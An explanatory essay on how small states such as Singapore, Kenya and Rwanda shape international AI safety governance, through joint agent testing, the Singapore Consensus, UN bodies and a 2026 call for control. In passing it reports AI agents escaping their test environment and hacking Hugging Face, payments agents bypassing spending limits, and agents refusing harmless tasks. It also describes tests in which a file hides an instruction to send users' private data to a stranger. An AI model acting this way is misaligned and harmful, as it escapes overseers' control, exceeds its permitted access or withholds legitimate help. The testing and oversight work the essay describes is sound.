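Vij and colleagues offer lessons for developers, such as training and testing models on material written in each language instead of translated from English. They do not report that Google, Mistral or any other developer changed a model because of the exercise. Because the scores were anonymous, customers could not use them to choose the safer model, which removed one source of pressure on developers. Neither model was near the frontier by 2026, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a warning about the most capable systems.

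### From chatbots to agents

The network's third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates it to July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. In Singapore's part, the institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the agent had to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. It passed if it finished the user's task and ignored the instruction.

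The models passed about 46 and 23 percent of the tasks on average, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous agents from incompetent ones, and some of the incompetent ones could become more dangerous as they improve.

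Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, covering scams such as phishing and impersonation. By joining the network, it could include its own concerns in a shared test that would have been expensive to build alone. Singapore and South Korea later designed a more realistic test of how agents leak data during routine work, described in *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*. So far, the clearest effect of the joint tests has been on later tests. Developers may have used the findings without announcing it, but no binding rule outside the EU requires them to use them.

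### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to influence what researchers study. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from universities, companies and governments took part, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *International joint testing exercise agentic testing evaluation report*. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from leading American and Chinese universities.

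The consensus divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment measures what a system can do and how likely it is to cause harm. Development means building systems that do what their designers intend. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. For an AI agent that makes payments, researchers would test whether it can get around its spending limit, train it to respect the limit, and build a way to detect and stop it if it exceeds the limit anyway.

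The document also lists research that competitors can share without giving up much of an advantage. Rival aircraft makers all benefit from knowing why a plane crashed, and AI developers may similarly benefit from better ways to detect loss of control. This is probably why Chinese and American researchers could agree on the list even though their governments agree on little about AI.

The organisers call the consensus a living document, meaning they can revise it. Singapore's joint tests have since added to the work on risk assessment. But the consensus does not commit anyone to spend money, and companies were already working in all three areas, so it is hard to show that it led to any later research.

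### A mediator between Washington and Beijing

The conference showed that Singapore can bring together experts from the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) makes a larger claim about "technological swing states", which have technical ability and work with both powers without belonging fully to either side.

Tran starts from the premise that even a developer cannot fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and that companies and governments have reasons to keep their models secret. Outsiders therefore have to rely on audits, certificates and disclosure instead of inspecting how a model reasons. Tran argues that if Washington and Beijing cannot trust each other's claims, a capable third country could gain influence by running checks that both accept.

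The evidence is three case studies. South Korea delayed choosing sides and obtained American permission for Samsung and SK Hynix to keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. India used its G20 presidency to steer discussion towards development and inclusion. Singapore works with each power on particular subjects and offers rules that companies can use alongside other countries' standards.

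In these cases, countries protected their interests or influenced discussion, but none is an example of the two powers accepting a third country's certificate for a frontier model. South Korea's permission also depended on Washington, which by mid-2025 was considering withdrawing it. Tran calls the study an initial exploration and does not claim a direct link between a country's position and its influence.

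Certification would also require access that Singapore lacks. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to release models that could help someone make a biological weapon. To check a Chinese model, Singapore's institute would need to test it before release, with its safeguards removed, and convince Beijing that the results would not reach American intelligence agencies. Washington would need the same assurance about Chinese agencies before it allowed tests of American models. Singapore belongs to a testing network that includes the United States but not China, which might make Beijing harder to convince.

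Singapore is building some of the skills needed for joint safety testing. It has introduced an accreditation programme for companies that test AI, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*. A government can accredit companies to test ordinary business software long before rival powers would trust them to test a frontier model.

The United States and China reached their most important recent AI agreement without a mediator, as far as published accounts show. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A small state might still help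 with hosting or technical preparation, but the two governments can negotiate directly when they want to.

Even an ambitious treaty might leave small states with a minor role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. The two countries would initially run the treaty's executive council, and each would carry out its own checks.

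Other countries would mostly join later, but the plan would still need them, because a developer could otherwise move its computers to a country outside the treaty. Singapore, for example, would have to admit inspectors to its data centres. That gives a small state with data centres some bargaining power, although Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to use sanctions against countries that refuse to join.

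### The small states' forum and playbook

The Forum of Small States (FOSS), which Singapore founded in 1992, has 108 members, more than half of the United Nations' membership. The forum is informal and does not vote as a bloc. Its digital branch, Digital FOSS, lets members share experience on technology policy.

In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda issued the *AI Playbook for Small States* through this branch. It draws on members' experience and recommends that governments develop local talent and plan for shortages of money, computing power and specialists. It also recommends that they consider safety and the effects on society as they adopt AI, and that small states work together. A ministry can follow most of this advice without anyone else's agreement.

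The playbook has to serve very different countries. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, while almost everyone in Singapore does. A system for testing chatbots does little for a district without a reliable connection. The advice is also voluntary and aimed at governments, so it puts no pressure on frontier developers. Its main value is that a small ministry can learn from a similar country instead of starting with a law written for Europe.

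### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia later became co-chairs of the dialogue. The panel has 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality, so large countries cannot fill it with their own experts. The United States voted against appointing the members in February 2026 but could not block the appointments.

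The panel can give small governments expertise they could not afford alone. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it published an account in September 2026 of how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. An official in Kigali could use that account to decide what access to give an agent, but the panel cannot order OpenAI to change anything.

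The dialogue gives every country a chance to speak, and interest in AI has grown quickly. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five in 2022. But the American science adviser told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." As long as that remains American policy, a majority at the UN can study frontier AI and recommend rules, but it can't impose them on American developers.

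### A call for control and a proposal to share incidents

Some governments have formed a smaller coalition instead of waiting for every country to join. On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators. They also called for shared reporting of serious incidents and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and help verify compliance.

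The signatories included Singapore, Kazakhstan and Kenya, but also Germany and Canada, so this was not simply a coalition of small states. Rwanda, Taiwan, the United States and China were not on the original list. According to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), the absence of the United States and China raised doubts about global rules. The call is a political statement and does not bind its signatories.

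At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incidents, decide what information to collect and test a secure way to exchange it. The countries would include near misses, as aviation authorities do, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

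This could help with the failed payments agent in Nairobi. Kenya could ask its own payments company for a report and compare it with one from a bank in Singapore that used the same model. If both agents had bypassed a limit after the same update, the two governments would have much better evidence to show the developer. They could find the pattern without the developer's cooperation, but would still need it to fix the model. The pilot was only a proposal in October, and its value would depend on whether companies were willing to admit their mistakes.

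### The 1.5 °C goal

Small states have tried before to restrain activities that mostly take place in more powerful countries. In the years before the 2015 Paris Agreement, most governments discussed limiting global warming to 2 °C. Low-lying island states argued for 1.5 °C because some of them might not survive 2 °C of warming.

The small island states had a negotiating group, the Alliance of Small Island States, and a proposed temperature limit that scientists could examine. In 2015, an expert review reported that 2 °C of warming could not be treated as a safe limit. In Paris, Tony de Brum, the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, helped assemble a coalition that came to include the European Union and the United States. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so large emitters could not outvote the islands.

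The final text commits governments to keep warming well below 2 °C and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. The islands changed the text, but they had to accept 1.5 °C as an aim rather than a firm limit. The accompanying decision also ruled out using the agreement's article on climate damage as a basis for compensation.

The effect on what governments did was weaker. The Paris conference asked the UN's climate science panel to study warming of 1.5 °C, and the panel's 2018 report found that limiting warming to that level would require carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Many governments then adopted targets for about that date. But global emissions continued to rise, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average. Where countries did cut emissions, cheaper solar and wind power was also part of the reason.

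### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took the opposite approach and negotiated without the nuclear-armed states, which stayed away. They adopted the text by a vote of 122 to 1, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

The treaty's text is much stricter than the Paris Agreement. It bans members from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, or allowing another country to station them on their territory. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested hundreds of nuclear weapons, has joined. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty does not bind them, and most have continued to modernise their arsenals.

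The treaty restricts its members, and supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons less acceptable. But the countries that gave up the most under the treaty had no nuclear weapons.

### What an AI coalition could change

The two campaigns suggest that small states can add an ambitious goal to an agreement that includes powerful countries, though probably in softer language. If those countries stay out, small states can write a strict text, but it does not bind the main actors. The September 2026 call has both weaknesses, since its language is not binding and the two leading AI powers did not sign it.

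However, unlike nuclear-armed states, AI developers want to sell their product to the coalition's members. The group also includes the European Commission, which can enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Public buyers in the other countries could refuse to buy any frontier model that had not passed an independent test before release, and they would not have to wait for the US or China to agree.

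The climate goal influenced national plans after scientists had turned it into a date for reaching net zero. An AI coalition would need something equally definite, such as a list of dangerous capabilities, a test for each and a result that would stop members from buying a system. Agreeing on these would be difficult, because trained reviewers in the joint testing exercises still disagree about what counts as a safe answer. But while a developer could easily afford to lose Kazakhstan's contracts alone, rejecting the coalition's test would risk its contracts in more than 20 countries.
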